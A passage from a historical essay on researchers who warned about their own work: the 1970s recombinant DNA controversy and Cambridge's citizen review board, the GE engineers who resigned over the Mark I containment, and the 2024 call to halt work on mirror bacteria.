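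In January 1977 the board recommended allowing P3 research under the NIH guidelines, with some extra precautions. Dalton reported in *DNA, Eventually*, a Harvard Crimson article, that the most important precaution required every P3 experiment to use bacteria weakened to at least the EK2 level. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biochemist who supported the research, thought that would be safe enough even for P4 experiments. Hayes replied that NIH might later move some P4 experiments down to P3, and that the precaution caused researchers little trouble. Wald praised the board's "sober judgement" although he still opposed the research.

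Vellucci wanted to extend the halt by 90 days, but the council agreed to only 30. The delay did not affect Harvard, whose laboratory would not be ready until May or June, but it held up MIT, where some P3 laboratories were ready. In February the council rejected Vellucci's proposal for a complete ban and then unanimously passed the board's recommendations. According to Dalton, in *City Council Approves DNA Research*, Vellucci voted for them but filed an affidavit recording his opposition. Councilor Barbara Ackerman said that if scientists could not work in their laboratories, "they'll do it in their basements in Belmont", a nearby town. The halt had lasted about seven months, roughly as long as the biologists' own moratorium.

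The new law banned P4 experiments in Cambridge and created a five-member committee to oversee all recombinant DNA work in the city. According to the National Library of Medicine, the law also required that laboratory workers receive safety training and that technicians be represented on the committees that reviewed experiments. Technicians handled the bacteria every day, but nobody had consulted them as a group at Asilomar.

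At Asilomar, Alexander Capron had told the scientists that they were not competent to weigh the risks and benefits for everyone else. The Cambridge board showed that laypeople could learn enough to do part of that job. Residents had more reason to trust the board's verdict than the scientists', because its members did not need the research to continue. But the two verdicts were close, so a defender of self-regulation could say the extra months achieved little. The board was also checking rules that experts had already written, and it did not have to decide whether society wanted the technology at all.

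### How the federal bills failed

Ann Arbor, San Diego and Princeton also debated restrictions. Berg went from city councils to university boards, trying to prevent what he called "pre-emptive strikes" against the research. He told a senator that the exercise had become "nightmarish and disastrous" for him and many of his colleagues.

By 1978 members of Congress had introduced 16 bills. Early in 1977 Representative Richard Ottinger of New York proposed enforcing the NIH guidelines with prison terms and fines of up to $50,000. Kennedy wanted a national commission of 11 members, most of them nonscientists, to license laboratories. According to Reason's *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain*, the commission would also have sent out inspectors, and scientists could have been fined up to $10,000 a day for each violation.

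Berg told Congress that attempts to control the content and methods of research would "stultify the creativity and initiative" that had produced gene splicing, and would discourage young scientists. When a California legislator implied that Berg supported a bill to establish permanent rules at least as strict as NIH's, Berg wrote back that he was "unalterably opposed" to its intent.

Joshua Lederberg, who had voted against the Asilomar statement, was willing to accept a federal law if it stopped every town from writing its own. In an April 8 letter to Kennedy, Lederberg (1977) complained that scientists could not know what rules to follow while each community reopened the debate. He suggested that federal law override local rules on dangers to the whole country, and that local governments keep control over any special burden on their own residents. Norton Zinder, another signer of the 1974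 letter, lobbied against a restrictive bill in New York. The legislature passed it, but Governor Hugh Carey vetoed it in the summer of 1977 as a restriction on academic freedom.

In September 1977 Kennedy put off action on his own bill. Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech's 1st "Asilomar Moment"* says the legislation died in a House committee, partly because the chairmen of the committee and of the subcommittee working on it disliked each other. Distillations gives more credit to the scientists' opposition. Both probably mattered, and a new agency also became harder to argue for as time passed and nobody got sick.

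Berg asked for restrictions in 1974 and fought them in 1977. These positions may have been consistent, since he had wanted temporary rules that scientists could loosen as they learned more, and Congress might have taken years to amend a law. In *The recombinant DNA controversy* (1995), Berg and Singer recommended this approach for other technologies with uncertain risks. Yet the NIH guidelines were also slow to change. LeRoy Walters, who served on the NIH committee, writes in a foreword to Fredrickson's memoir that the 1976 version lacked a clear process for revision. A law would also have applied to companies that took no NIH money.

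### The patent and Genentech

While the biologists were debating safety, Stanford was preparing to make money from the method.

| Date | Safety rules | Patent and company |
|---|---|---|
| April to July 1974 | Berg's group drafts and publishes its letter | Cohen describes the invention to Stanford's licensing office on June 24 |
| November 1974 | Moratorium in force | Stanford applies for a patent |
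| February to March 1975 | Asilomar replaces the moratorium with rules | On March 31 the patent office allows most of the claims on the method |
| April to June 1976 | NIH issues its guidelines on June 23 | Boyer and Robert Swanson, a young investor, found Genentech in April |
| 1980 | NIH moves nearly all experiments to its lowest level of concern | Genentech goes public, and the patent is granted |

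Yi traces the patent to Niels Reimers, a manager in Stanford's licensing office. In May 1974 Reimers read a *New York Times* article about Morrow's experiment with frog genes. The article suggested that bacteria might one day make insulin. Cohen hesitated, but Reimers persuaded him that universities should not leave the profits from their research to private industry.

Morrow had done much of the frog experiment and was surprised that Stanford did not consider him an inventor. He refused to sign away his claim and wrote to Berg about it a month before Asilomar. On February 10, 1975, Reimers reported on talks with Stanford's biochemists about how it looked to file for a patent while advising other scientists to "go slow". In Berg's office, they discussed dropping the application or giving the invention to an outside organization, but Stanford kept it.

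Berg did not tell the conference about the patent. South Seattle Emerald's *Scientists Came Together to Set Biosafety Standards at Asilomar* (2025), which summarizes an article by the historian Matthew Cobb, says he feared that news of it would make the meeting look like a scheme to end the moratorium and make money. Rumors spread anyway. Robert Helling, who had worked with Cohen and Boyer and also refused to sign away his claim, asked Cohen about the patent at Asilomar, but Cohen would not discuss it.

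Because Berg did not tell them, most participants voted on the rules without knowing that two of their colleagues were named in a patent on the method. The patent's value depended on others being free to use the method, so Stanford and the inventors had an interest in a short moratorium and light rules. The participants had been called together to judge whether the work should resume, and they were entitled to know about that interest.

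The patent does not explain why the biologists raised the alarm, however. They asked everyone to delay some uses of the method, which people hoping to profit from it would have been unlikely to do. Berg had not invented the method and had reservations about patenting academic work. He had also given up his own experiment in 1971, long before there was anything to patent. The timing of the application has an innocent explanation too. American law gave inventors a year after publication to file, and Cohen and Boyer had published their first paper on the method in November 1973.

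Cohen's position is harder to judge. He wrote to Stanford's patent lawyer in January 1975 that the university had taken the initiative and that he would not gain personally. Yet the South Seattle Emerald reports that the patent earned about $255 million for the two universities and the two inventors. Cohen's vote against the Asilomar statement is consistent with an interest in lighter rules, but also with the reason he gave, that he had not seen the final wording. In June 1976 he told Reimers he would not object if Stanford dropped the patent.

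Cohen also argued that the patent could make research safer, because Stanford would require licensed companies to follow the NIH guidelines. This might have helped close the gap in the federal rules, but Stanford had no patent to enforce until 1980. Reimers had admitted in 1974 that the main safeguard was the responsible conduct of scientists.

That safeguard failed at least once at Boyer's university. Early in 1977 Axel Ullrich, a researcher in Howard Goodman's laboratory in San Francisco, cloned rat insulin genes using a plasmid that NIH had approved but not yet certified, a distinction he had misunderstood. His group discovered the mistake on February 4 but kept working with the clones into March and later destroyed them. The university investigated only after rumors spread. An observer who spent time in Boyer's laboratory wrote that among the young scientists racing to clone insulin,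 "it seemed almost chic not to know the NIH rules". All this gave critics of self-policing better evidence than the patent did.

In February 1977, Boyer saved Genentech time by arranging for chemists at the City of Hope hospital to build an artificial human insulin gene. This was legal because the strictest rules, which required a P4 laboratory for cloning the natural gene, did not apply to the artificial version. Genentech announced human insulin from bacteria the next year. Yi suggests that another group might have been first without the rules that came out of Asilomar. That doesn't mean Boyer supported the moratorium to handicap his rivals, because he switched to artificial genes after the rules were in force, and they had applied to his university laboratory as well.

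### Why NIH relaxed the rules

In February 1978 Berg drafted an update to the 1974 letter. He wrote that more than 250 studies had used recombinant DNA with "no indication of harm to humans or the environment". He never published it, because the threat of legislation was already fading. NIH relaxed its guidelines at the end of the year.

Biologists had also learned more about the bacteria and the genes. Fredrickson notes that scientists at a 1977 conference in Falmouth dismissed the possibility that the laboratory strain of *E. coli* could become a serious human germ. That same year, researchers discovered that animal genes contain stretches that a cell must edit out before it can make a protein. Bacteria cannot do this, so a random piece of animal DNA was much less likely to make a working protein in *E. coli* than people had feared in 1975. Genentech's artificial genes had no such stretches,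 so bacteria could use them.

There was also commercial and political pressure to loosen the rules. Yi thinks the hope of profit contributed, and Xconomy says politicians came to see biotechnology as an industry that Japan might take over. By January 1980, NIH was funding more than 1,000 recombinant DNA projects. Some of the Asilomar organizers then wanted to make the remaining rules voluntary. Distillations says NIH did so in 1981, but Walters describes a compromise in which Fredrickson loosened the rules further and kept the committee. Walters's account is more reliable here because he was closer to the decision.

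### Was the warning a mistake?

Berg's 250 studies were weaker evidence of safety than they sound. If each study had the same independent chance p of causing a harm that people would notice, the chance that none of them did would be

(1 − p)²⁵⁰

If each study had a 1.2% chance of causing a disaster, there would have been about a 5% chance of seeing no harm in 250 studies, so the clean record was good evidence against a risk that high. But if the risk were one in 10,000 per study, there would still have been a 97.5% chance of seeing no harm. The scientists had also used containment and avoided the most dangerous experiments, so their record could not show that the precautions were unnecessary.

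The evidence is much stronger now. By 1995, according to Berg and Singer, scientists had done "literally millions of experiments" without any documented hazard to public health, and most of the work was no longer regulated. A risk of one in 10,000 per experiment would have caused about 100 accidents in a million experiments. Berg and Singer accepted that those who had expected no risk were right. So Watson was right about the danger, at least for the kinds of experiment that laboratories went on to do.

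Watson may still have been wrong about the warning. Fredrickson argues that nobody should judge Asilomar by the harmless decades that followed, because the participants could not have known about them. Walters makes a similar point and adds that scientists already knew germs, radiation and chemicals had harmed laboratory workers. Watson's best reply is that some reassuring evidence existed in 1975. Ephraim Anderson and another British scientist told the conference that the laboratory strain was unlikely to pass plasmids to other gut bacteria. But this evidence did not cover tumor viruses, and the animal-gene discovery was still two years away.

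Walters thinks that the conference and the NIH rules set the field back by two or three years at most. The delay hurt people who needed new drugs, but that harm was limited, and the harm from an epidemic might not have been. A short delay was therefore reasonable in 1974, even if the chance of disaster was small. Keeping strict rules was harder to justify once the evidence had changed, and by early 1979 Singer herself was complaining that the committee had come to resemble a "ponderous" regulatory agency.

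Berg was less sure at the time. In March 1977 the journalist Jim Lehrer asked him on television whether he regretted speaking out. Berg said it had been right "in that time and place" but that he did not know what he would say if he had to do it again. He later took pride in the conference, while admitting that "we bungled things". Baltimore thought "things would have been a lot worse had we not done what we did". He may be right, since a frightened Congress might have passed a harsh law if outsiders had raised the alarm first. But the organizers' warning caused much of the fear that led to the bills.

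### The fiftieth anniversary

Recent critics care more about whom the biologists left out than about whether they misjudged the risk. Hurlbut (2025), in *Taking responsibility*, argues that scientists treat Asilomar as a model because it let them govern themselves, and that this kept the public quiet for a while but produced "reactive distrust" in the long run. That link is hard to prove, because people had other reasons to distrust genetic engineering, including the conduct of the companies that sold it.

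The Ford School of Public Policy's *Viewing Asilomar from the Global South* (2025) summarizes Shobita Parthasarathy's criticism that the conference encouraged scientists to think that only experts should shape the rules and that physical danger mattered most. They were then unprepared for disputes over genetically modified crops in poorer countries, where farmers and governments also cared about patents and who would control the seeds. Some of those governments banned or suspended the crops.

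Berg defended the narrow agenda by saying the other issues were less urgent. That is a fair defense for human genetic engineering, but a weaker one for patents, since Stanford had already applied for one, and for weapons. The organizers had kept weapons off the agenda because a 1972 treaty already covered them. But according to the South Seattle Emerald, three of the Soviet scientists at Asilomar hid their links to a secret program that planned to use recombinant DNA in biological weapons. Discussing weapons would probably not have stopped the Soviet program, but it might have made the other participants less trusting.

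Cobb, who brought much of this to light, offers praise as well as criticism. In *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will* (2025), Cobb writes that anyone who uses insulin "should be grateful for genetic engineering and Asilomar". The historian Luis Campos, who helped organize an anniversary meeting at Asilomar in February 2025, values the original conference because scientists who disagreed managed to act before they knew who was right.

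The organizers of the 2025 meeting invited a much broader group. About 300 people from 25 countries, including artists, social scientists and members of indigenous organizations, discussed subjects from AI to mirror life. They produced 27 requests for action, called entreaties, each of which needed the support of only 10% of the participants. They found it harder to agree on a commitment. Making Science Public's *Asilomar 1975 and 2025* points out that nobody in 2025 promised to do anything, while the scientists of 1975 had promised to restrict their own work, which gave NIH something to turn into rules.

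Historians of Cambridge answer the complaint about exclusion differently. Scheffler (2025) argues that local rules in the Boston area helped the biotechnology industry there, and that communities asked broader questions than the scientists had. The region now has the world's densest cluster of biotechnology companies. Clear rules probably reassured investors and neighbors, but Harvard and MIT would have attracted companies anyway, and some work went elsewhere at first. Xconomy reports that the Harvard biologist Thomas Maniatis moved his research to Cold Spring Harbor, and that Biogen, founded in 1978, put its first major laboratory in Geneva.

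In June 2026 the MIT Museum held a symposium on the Cambridge debate, and actors restaged the debate as *No Recombination without Representation*. Michael John Gorman, the museum's director, then proposed Cambridge as a model for governing AI. MIT STS Program's *Michael John Gorman Publishes Op-Ed in the Observer* (2026) quotes his claim that the citizens "gave us both safety and the most innovative square mile on the planet". He gives them too much credit for safety, because the research also turned out to be safe in places without a citizens' board like Cambridge's. He argues more convincingly that ordinary people can judge a new technology if they get enough time and information. Gorman also acknowledges that recombinant DNA was confined to a handful of laboratories, whereas AI is already in clinics, courts and classrooms, which makes the Cambridge model harder to copy.

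## Three General Electric reactor engineers who resigned in 1976

In February 1976, Dale Bridenbaugh, Richard Hubbard and Gregory Minor resigned from General Electric (GE) and said publicly that nuclear power was unsafe. The three engineers had spent most of their careers helping GE build and promote reactors. They left to campaign for Proposition 15, a measure on California's June ballot that could have closed every nuclear plant in the state.

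All three were middle managers at GE's nuclear division in San Jose. According to Time's *The San Jose Three*, Hubbard, 38, designed control rooms and had worked with government regulators, while Minor, also 38, was responsible for many safety and control systems. Bridenbaugh, 44, ran a program to find out whether a GE design called the Mark I containment was strong enough.

In his resignation letter, Minor (1976) told his manager that reactors, their fuel and their waste were not safe, and that nobody could prevent major accidents or sabotage. He refused to help one generation enjoy 30 years of nuclear power and leave waste that would endanger thousands of later generations. He was also dismayed by the industry's campaign against Proposition 15, which he thought played on people's fears for their jobs. A fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama in March 1975 had shaken his faith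 in the safety systems. "I thought we had built in overkill," he told the press. All three men objected to American plans to sell reactors to Israel, Egypt and South Africa.

Minor's letter does not mention the Mark I. ABC News' *Mark 1 Nuclear Reactor Design Caused GE Scientist To Quit In Protest* (2011) gives the design as the reason all three resigned, but that explanation fits Bridenbaugh much better than Minor. In 1976 the three engineers argued against nuclear power as a whole, and some of their arguments concerned issues such as exports to Egypt, on which reactor engineers had no special authority.

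### How the Mark I is meant to work

A reactor's containment is the sealed structure meant to hold steam and radioactive material if a pipe breaks. GE had put its early boiling water reactors inside large steel spheres. At a meeting transcribed by the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (2011), Bridenbaugh recalled that the sphere at Dresden 1, where he first worked, was 190 feet across. Spheres became too expensive as reactors grew, so GE developed the Mark I, which was nearly ten times smaller even for reactors some five times as powerful, leaving about a fiftieth of the space per unit of power.

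The Mark I can be small because it uses water to get rid of the steam. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Safety Evaluation Report Mark I Containment Long-Term Program* (1980) describes what should happen after a large pipe breaks:

1. Steam and hot water rush into the drywell, a steel vessel around the reactor, and the pressure there rises.
2. The pressure drives gas and steam through large vents into a torus, a doughnut-shaped tank half full of water that encircles the drywell. The vents feed dozens of pipes that end three or four feet below the surface.
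3. The water cools the steam and turns it back into liquid. Liquid takes up far less room than steam, so the pressure falls.
4. Pumps send water from the torus to cool the reactor's fuel.

The torus therefore has two jobs, and if it burst, the plant could lose cooling water as well as its barrier against radiation.

### What the designers left out

The gas that fills the drywell before an accident reaches the water ahead of most of the steam and does not condense. It forms large bubbles that first push down on the torus, then throw a thick layer of water upward. The water hits the pipes above and compresses the air at the top of the torus, pushing the whole torus up. This takes three to five seconds. Afterward, the steam condenses in bursts that shake the pipes and the walls.

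GE's original designers had allowed for pressure, heat, earthquakes and the weight of the water, but not for these sudden movements. They had relied on tests from 1958 to 1962, some of which simulated breaks about twice as large as the worst a plant had to survive. Those larger breaks gave them a generous margin on the pressures they measured, but not on forces they had not looked for. Between 1972 and 1974, GE engineers found the upward surge while testing a newer design, the Mark III, with better instruments, and foreign tests revealed the shaking.

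GE shared its results with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). In February and April 1975, the NRC asked every owner of a Mark I plant to calculate the missing forces and check whether the containment could withstand them. The owners turned to GE, which put Bridenbaugh in charge of the work. When he resigned the next year, the regulator, the manufacturer and the owners all already knew about the defect, but they disagreed about whether the plants should keep running while the work was under way.

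### Running the plants during the repairs

Bridenbaugh told Today in 2011 that he had wanted some plants shut down until the analysis was finished, and that he left because GE and the utilities did not. He said the early work had turned into defending continued operation by arguing that an accident was improbable.

The NRC temporarily accepted that argument. Its staff checked the containments against the most probable forces, not the worst ones, and asked for a safety factor of two, meaning a structure should fail only at twice the expected load. In December 1977 they concluded that this was enough to protect the public and exempted the plants from the normal strength requirements for about two years.

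Invented numbers show why both sides had a case. Suppose that each reactor had one chance in 10,000 per year of a large pipe break. If 20 reactors ran for five years, the chance of at least one break would be about

20 × 5 × 1/10,000 = 1%

The plants would very probably get through the repairs unharmed, as they in fact did. But the NRC's own advisers wanted new reactors to have less than one chance in a million per year of an accident with serious consequences for the public. At these odds, a reactor could meet that goal only if fewer than one break in 100 led to such an accident:

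1/10,000 × 1/100 = 1/1,000,000

It was hard to be that confident about a containment while engineers were still working out the forces on it.

The owners had planned to finish in 1979, but the NRC did not approve the general methods until 1980 and issued a supplement in 1982. Each plant then had to apply them. Bridenbaugh said some plants ran for up to 12 or 13 years outside the terms of their original licenses. The case for waiting was reasonable in 1976 but weakened with each extension.

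### The hearings in Congress

The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy held hearings on the engineers' charges from February 18 to March 4. The three men testified, as did Robert Pollard, an engineer who had just resigned from the NRC. The hearing record, *Investigation of charges relating to nuclear reactor safety* (1976), runs to 1,797 pages.

Dade Moeller chaired the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of experts that reviewed the NRC's work. His committee testified that the four engineers' concerns were "for the most part" not new to it. When the Joint Committee asked which ones were new, Moeller (1976) listed six in *Response to Questions Regarding ACRS Testimony*. They included possible damage to the concrete pedestal under a reactor, a chain reaction in stored fuel while crews fought a fire, outdated training simulators, control rooms that differed from plant to plant, and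 tests of the sprays that cool the fuel in an emergency. The NRC's staff had already decided that the pedestal, the stored fuel and the simulators were not a problem, so they had not told Moeller's committee about them.

The Mark I's problem was serious even though it was familiar. The engineers' points about simulators and control rooms also looked stronger three years later, when confused operators at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania made a small failure much worse and part of the reactor's fuel melted.

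Moeller defended the NRC's staff as dedicated and competent. But he acknowledged that some of them liked to have a solution nearly ready when they reported a new problem, which might affect when they reported it. He also said a plant might be justified in running with an unsolved problem "for a limited period" if the problem could cause a serious but unlikely accident and fixing it would take long study or major changes. Only a few such problems would be tolerable at once, because the risks added up. The Mark I closely fits his description of such a problem, though Moeller did not name it.

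GE denied that the engineers had ever told management of "any broad concern about their work or about nuclear power". The engineers said they had told their superiors of their doubts. Both statements could be true if Bridenbaugh had argued about the Mark I without questioning nuclear power in general. GE officials added that hundreds of people in the industry were convinced that reactors could be safe. Yet GE's own researchers wrote in a report, quoted by the Center for Public Integrity, that Mark I containments were "likely to be redesigned and retrofitted".

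### Motives and Proposition 15

The engineers' critics focused on their timing and their associates. All three belonged to the Creative Initiative Foundation, a California group that taught reverence for life. A former member said people in the group had "a fervor about changing the world for the better." In December the three had decided to resign, and they then planned the announcement with another member, James Burch, who ran Project Survival, a group campaigning for Proposition 15. Bridenbaugh admitted that the foundation's classes might have "sensitized" them to the hazards of nuclear plants.

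Time reported that Burch helped them get the most out of the announcement, which is hardly surprising, since they had said openly that they were leaving to work for the measure. Their shared membership matters more, because agreement among three engineers is stronger evidence when they reach their conclusions separately than when they have discussed them in the same group. GE's hundreds of confident engineers were not independent of one another either, since their jobs depended on the industry.

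Nobody doubted that the three were sincere, and their decision to give up well-paid jobs supports that. They later started a consulting firm, and Bridenbaugh worked for more than 20 state agencies. That work made up for some of the loss, but they could not have counted on it when they quit.

Environmental Law Reporter's *Fallout from the California Nuclear Initiative* (1976) explains that the measure would have required plants to cut their output to 60% unless Congress lifted a $560 million cap on damages from a nuclear accident or the operators found another way to guarantee full compensation. Two-thirds of the legislature would also have had to agree that safety systems had been proven in realistic tests and that waste could be stored safely. Unless both conditions were met, nuclear power in California could have ended by 1987. Supporters called the conditions safeguards, while opponents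 called them a disguised ban. Requiring realistic tests was a sensible response to a problem like the Mark I's, but requiring a two-thirds vote would have let a minority of legislators close plants whatever the tests found.

Opponents also argued that nuclear safety was too complicated for the public or its representatives to judge. Supporters answered that when experts disagreed so sharply, the public had to decide. The three engineers helped that argument simply by disagreeing with their former colleagues.

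The utilities and manufacturers had a $7 million campaign fund, while the other side had $1 million. Nader's *A Down-Home Review of Power* listed GE among the donors, so both the engineers and the company they had left were campaigning. Six days before the vote, the legislature passed three milder laws that restricted new plants until, among other things, there was a proven way to dispose of their waste.

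On June 8 voters rejected Proposition 15 by 67.49% to 32.51%, according to Ballotpedia's *California Proposition 15, Nuclear Power Plant Initiative (June 1976)*. *California's Proposition 15*, an analysis by the utility Pacific Gas and Electric, concludes that voters found the measure too drastic. The vote is weak evidence about the Mark I. In *Evaluating nuclear power*, Hensler and Hensler (1979) surveyed more than 1,000 adults and found that most knew very little about nuclear plants, and that their knowledge was almost unrelated to whether they supported the plants.

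### Repairs and further doubts

The owners of Mark I plants eventually strengthened the containments. GE told ABC News that it had reinforced steel structures and installed "quenchers", pipes with many small holes that release steam into the water more gently. Owners could also fit deflectors to protect the vent pipes from rising water. In 2011 a GE spokesman told NBC Bay Area that Bridenbaugh's concerns "were thoroughly investigated and resolved in the 1970s". People had investigated them, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Item A-7* dates the solution to the 1982 supplement.

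These repairs dealt with a broken pipe, but the Mark I had another weakness. Badly overheated fuel produces hydrogen, and the water in the torus cannot condense hydrogen or air. The same amount of gas at the same temperature adds ten times as much pressure in a tenth of the space. Stephen Hanauer, a government safety official, had questioned this kind of containment in 1972. In 1986 Harold Denton, who ran the NRC's reactor office, told utility executives that, according to studies, the Mark I had "something like a 90 percent probability" of failing in a severe accident. In 1989 the NRC encouraged owners to add a strong vent that could release pressure to the outside before the containment burst. The vent would also release some radioactive material, but that was better than losing the whole structure.

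### What Fukushima shows

On March 11, 2011, a magnitude 9.0 earthquake and a tsunami struck the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, where five of the six reactors had Mark I containments. Peter Lyons of the Department of Energy told a U.S. Senate committee that the three operating reactors shut down as they should have and that backup generators started, but the tsunami then damaged the generators. Without power for cooling, the fuel in all three reactors melted. Hydrogen exploded in the reactor buildings, and radioactive material escaped.

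Many journalists treated this as the accident the engineers had predicted. Time's *Fukushima Reactor Flaws Were Predicted* says Bridenbaugh had doubted that the Mark I could hold the pressure of a meltdown, and NBC Bay Area says the three had worried about earthquakes. But the problem he was studying in 1975 was different:

| | Bridenbaugh's concern in 1975 | Fukushima in 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | A large pipe breaks | A tsunami knocks out backup power |
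| Danger to the containment | Surging water and bursts of steam | Heat, pressure and hydrogen from overheated fuel |
| Time | Seconds to minutes | Hours to days |
| Remedy | Stronger steel, deflectors and quenchers | Protected power supplies, cooling and reliable vents |

Bridenbaugh's statements were more cautious than the headlines. That March he said that, as far as he knew, the plant's owner had fixed the flaws he had worked on. He said the accident was not a direct result of the Mark I, and blamed the earthquake, the tsunami and a containment that was "less forgiving" than others. By October he was more critical, and told the NRC that the accident called the repairs into question, that the added vents seemed to have been inadequate, and that American Mark I plants should have firm deadlines for new safety studies.

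GE's *Mark I Containment Facts and The New York Times* (2011) argues that a boiling water reactor needs less containment space because it runs at about half the pressure of the main competing type. That is a fair answer to concerns about broken pipes, but not to concerns about hydrogen. GE also pointed out that the hydrogen had exploded outside the main containment, but the hydrogen came from the fuel, so it must have leaked or been let out of the containment first.

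Fukushima therefore supports the general criticism, which Hanauer and Denton had also made, that the Mark I left little room for error. It does not show that the containments would have failed after a pipe break in 1976, or that the later repairs were useless against one. A larger containment would probably have given the operators more time, but it might still have failed. Acton and Hibbs (2012) argue in *Why Fukushima Was Preventable* that the accident could have been avoided. Placing generators out of the water's reach might have prevented it without any change to the Mark I.

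The NRC refused a petition to immediately shut down the 23 American Mark I reactors, but agreed to review their vents and the backup power for their fuel pools. In 2012 it ordered owners to install more reliable vents.

### Leaving a company and warning from inside it

GE gave the regulator the test results that revealed the problem with the Mark I, but it did not warn the public. A manufacturer is better able than a former employee to reveal and fix such a problem, because it owns the test equipment and can pay for repairs. Bridenbaugh gave up access to those resources when he resigned. He could then speak freely, but 35 years later he could say only that "to the best of his knowledge" the repairs at Fukushima had been made.

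A company that warns the public about a product it sells, as some AI developers now do, has to explain why it is still selling it. It may believe the product is safe enough with precautions, or that a less careful competitor would take its place. It may also hope to look responsible or to shape the rules. People who resign, including those who have left AI companies, don't have to explain this, but their former employers can call them activists or say their information is out of date.

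Supporters of Proposition 15 asked why the industry insisted on the $560 million cap on damages if accidents were so unlikely. Opponents answered that the industry could not grow without the cap. A company can believe that a disaster is very unlikely and still want protection from one that would bankrupt it. But under the cap, people living near a plant had no guarantee of compensation for losses above that amount.

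## Mirror bacteria: researchers who warned and stopped, 2024 to 2026

In December 2024, 38 scientists argued in the journal *Science* that nobody should create mirror bacteria, which are hypothetical bacteria whose molecules are mirror images of those in natural life. Nobody yet knew how to make them when the paper, *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024), was published. Several of the scientists had once hoped to build them, including Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota who had shared in a 2019 grant to begin the work.

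### Left-handed and right-handed life

Many molecules come in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a left and a right hand. Chemists call this property chirality. Life almost always uses just one form of each molecule. Its DNA has right-handed building blocks, and its proteins have left-handed ones. Biological molecules work by fitting together, and replacing one with its mirror image usually spoils the fit.

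A mirror bacterium would reverse every one of these molecules. Evolution could not produce one, since it changes life in small steps and would have to flip everything at once. Given suitable food, the mirror bacterium would work exactly like its ordinary twin, but it would interact with the rest of life very differently. Adamala and colleagues reasoned in four steps:

1. The mirror bacterium could find food. Many natural nutrients would have the wrong handedness for it, but common bacteria such as *E. coli* can live on nutrients that have no handedness, so a mirror version could too.
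2. Its natural enemies would mostly leave it alone. The viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect it, and many predators might be unable to digest it.
3. It could infect people, animals and plants. Bacteria regularly leak through the skin, gut and lungs, and the immune system usually clears them. But immune cells detect invaders with receptors that have a handedness, and they normally cut up an invader's proteins to trigger the production of antibodies. Mirror proteins resist cutting.
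4. It could spread. Animals would carry it to new places, and bacteria surviving in soil or water would keep exposing new hosts.

The second step is the most certain. Jack Szostak, a Nobel laureate and coauthor, called the resistance to viruses "absolutely 100 percent sure" in Harvard Magazine's *The Dangers of Mirror Life* (2025). The third is based on experiments with single molecules, and the fourth on ecological forecasts about an organism that doesn't exist. Adamala and colleagues wrote only that they could not rule out lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species. According to IFLScience, another coauthor, the biochemist Michael Kay, told reporters that there was not enough information to estimate the risk definitively.

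### What it would take to build one

Chemists can already make large mirror proteins and stretches of mirror DNA thousands of units long. Other researchers are trying to assemble ordinary cells from nonliving parts. Someone who could do both could assemble a mirror cell. Sebastian Oehm, a coauthor of the warning, calls the two lines of research the ingredients and the recipe, and says in BBC Science Focus' *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (2026) that nobody has either yet.

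The hardest ingredient to make is the ribosome, the part of a cell that reads genetic instructions and makes proteins. It consists of more than 50 proteins folded together with long strands of RNA. According to Oehm, nobody can make even an ordinary ribosome from scratch that works well enough for a cell.

Researchers estimate that mirror bacteria are 10 to 30 years away and would cost about half a billion dollars to create, according to The Scientist's *Mirror Microbes Could End All Life on Earth*. Ting Zhu of Westlake University in China, whose laboratory makes mirror molecules, considers mirror bacteria far beyond present-day science. George Church, a Harvard geneticist who signed the warning, is more worried. Noema's *The Doomsday Organism* quotes him saying that somebody "sufficiently mischievous" could already start from published work. Both views could be correct, because work started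 now could still take decades.

### How Adamala and others changed course

In February 2019 about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met in northern Virginia to suggest daring projects to the National Science Foundation (NSF), a US government funder. One of their favorites was mirror bacteria, which might make long-lasting drugs and teach biologists about the origin of life. John Glass of the J. Craig Venter Institute, who was there, said that everybody "thought this was cool" (Ornes, 2026, *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*). That year the NSF awarded nearly $4 million to the University of California, San Diego, and Yale "to design, construct, and safely deploy synthetic mirror cells", according to the Congressional Research Service (2025).

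Chemists at Purdue University had pointed out in 1992 that normal life would have no defense against escaped mirror organisms, but biologists did not take the danger seriously while the organisms seemed far off. Glass says chemists and synthetic biologists were largely unaware of each other's progress. He remembers that nobody at the 2019 meeting was an expert in immunology or infectious disease.

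Kevin Esvelt, an MIT biologist who studies how people might misuse biotechnology, pressed the question. He had a grant from Open Philanthropy, a foundation now called Coefficient Giving. In February 2022 he described his worries over dinner to David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist, hoping that Relman would find a mistake. Relman did not, and neither did the ecologists and immunologists he then consulted. He and Szostak brought together a larger group, including Adamala, that spent late 2023 and early 2024 trying to disprove the claim that mirror cells would threaten humanity's existence.

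Timothy Hand, an immunologist at the University of Pittsburgh, first objected that the body can make antibodies against any shape. He dropped the objection when he considered that the body must detect an invader before it can make them. Glass said he felt more ill the longer he discussed the subject, because his work of the past 20 years might be helping to make a catastrophe possible. Adamala said she was embarrassed that she had not been the first to raise the risks. Berg, too, had first heard about the danger of his virus experiment from someone outside his laboratory.

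Adamala had a strong reason to look for flaws in an argument against her own project, so her agreement with it carries some weight. It carries less weight as evidence that the argument is true, because experts may fail to refute a prediction about an unknown organism simply for lack of data.

### The warning and its condition

A 299-page technical report accompanied the article in *Science*. The authors came from ten countries and, according to two of them writing for Think Global Health, included two Nobel laureates and 16 members of national academies. Most had never tried to build a mirror cell. They said most of them had been skeptical at first, and they asked that nobody create mirror organisms "unless compelling evidence emerges that mirror life would not pose extraordinary dangers".

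This puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants to go ahead. Adamala and colleagues rejected the use of weakened bacteria, the precaution that had helped end the 1974 moratorium, because a weakened mirror strain might evolve to overcome its weakness. Somebody might also remove the safeguards, which would be comparatively easy once a first strain existed.

Researchers could work toward meeting the condition without building the organism, by testing much of the argument with mirror molecules alone. If immune cells turned out to recognize mirror proteins quickly and reliably, the third step would be much weaker. The authors encouraged such studies, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research group, now offers grants for them. The ecological forecast would be harder to test this way, since molecules don't compete for food.

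### Objections and replies

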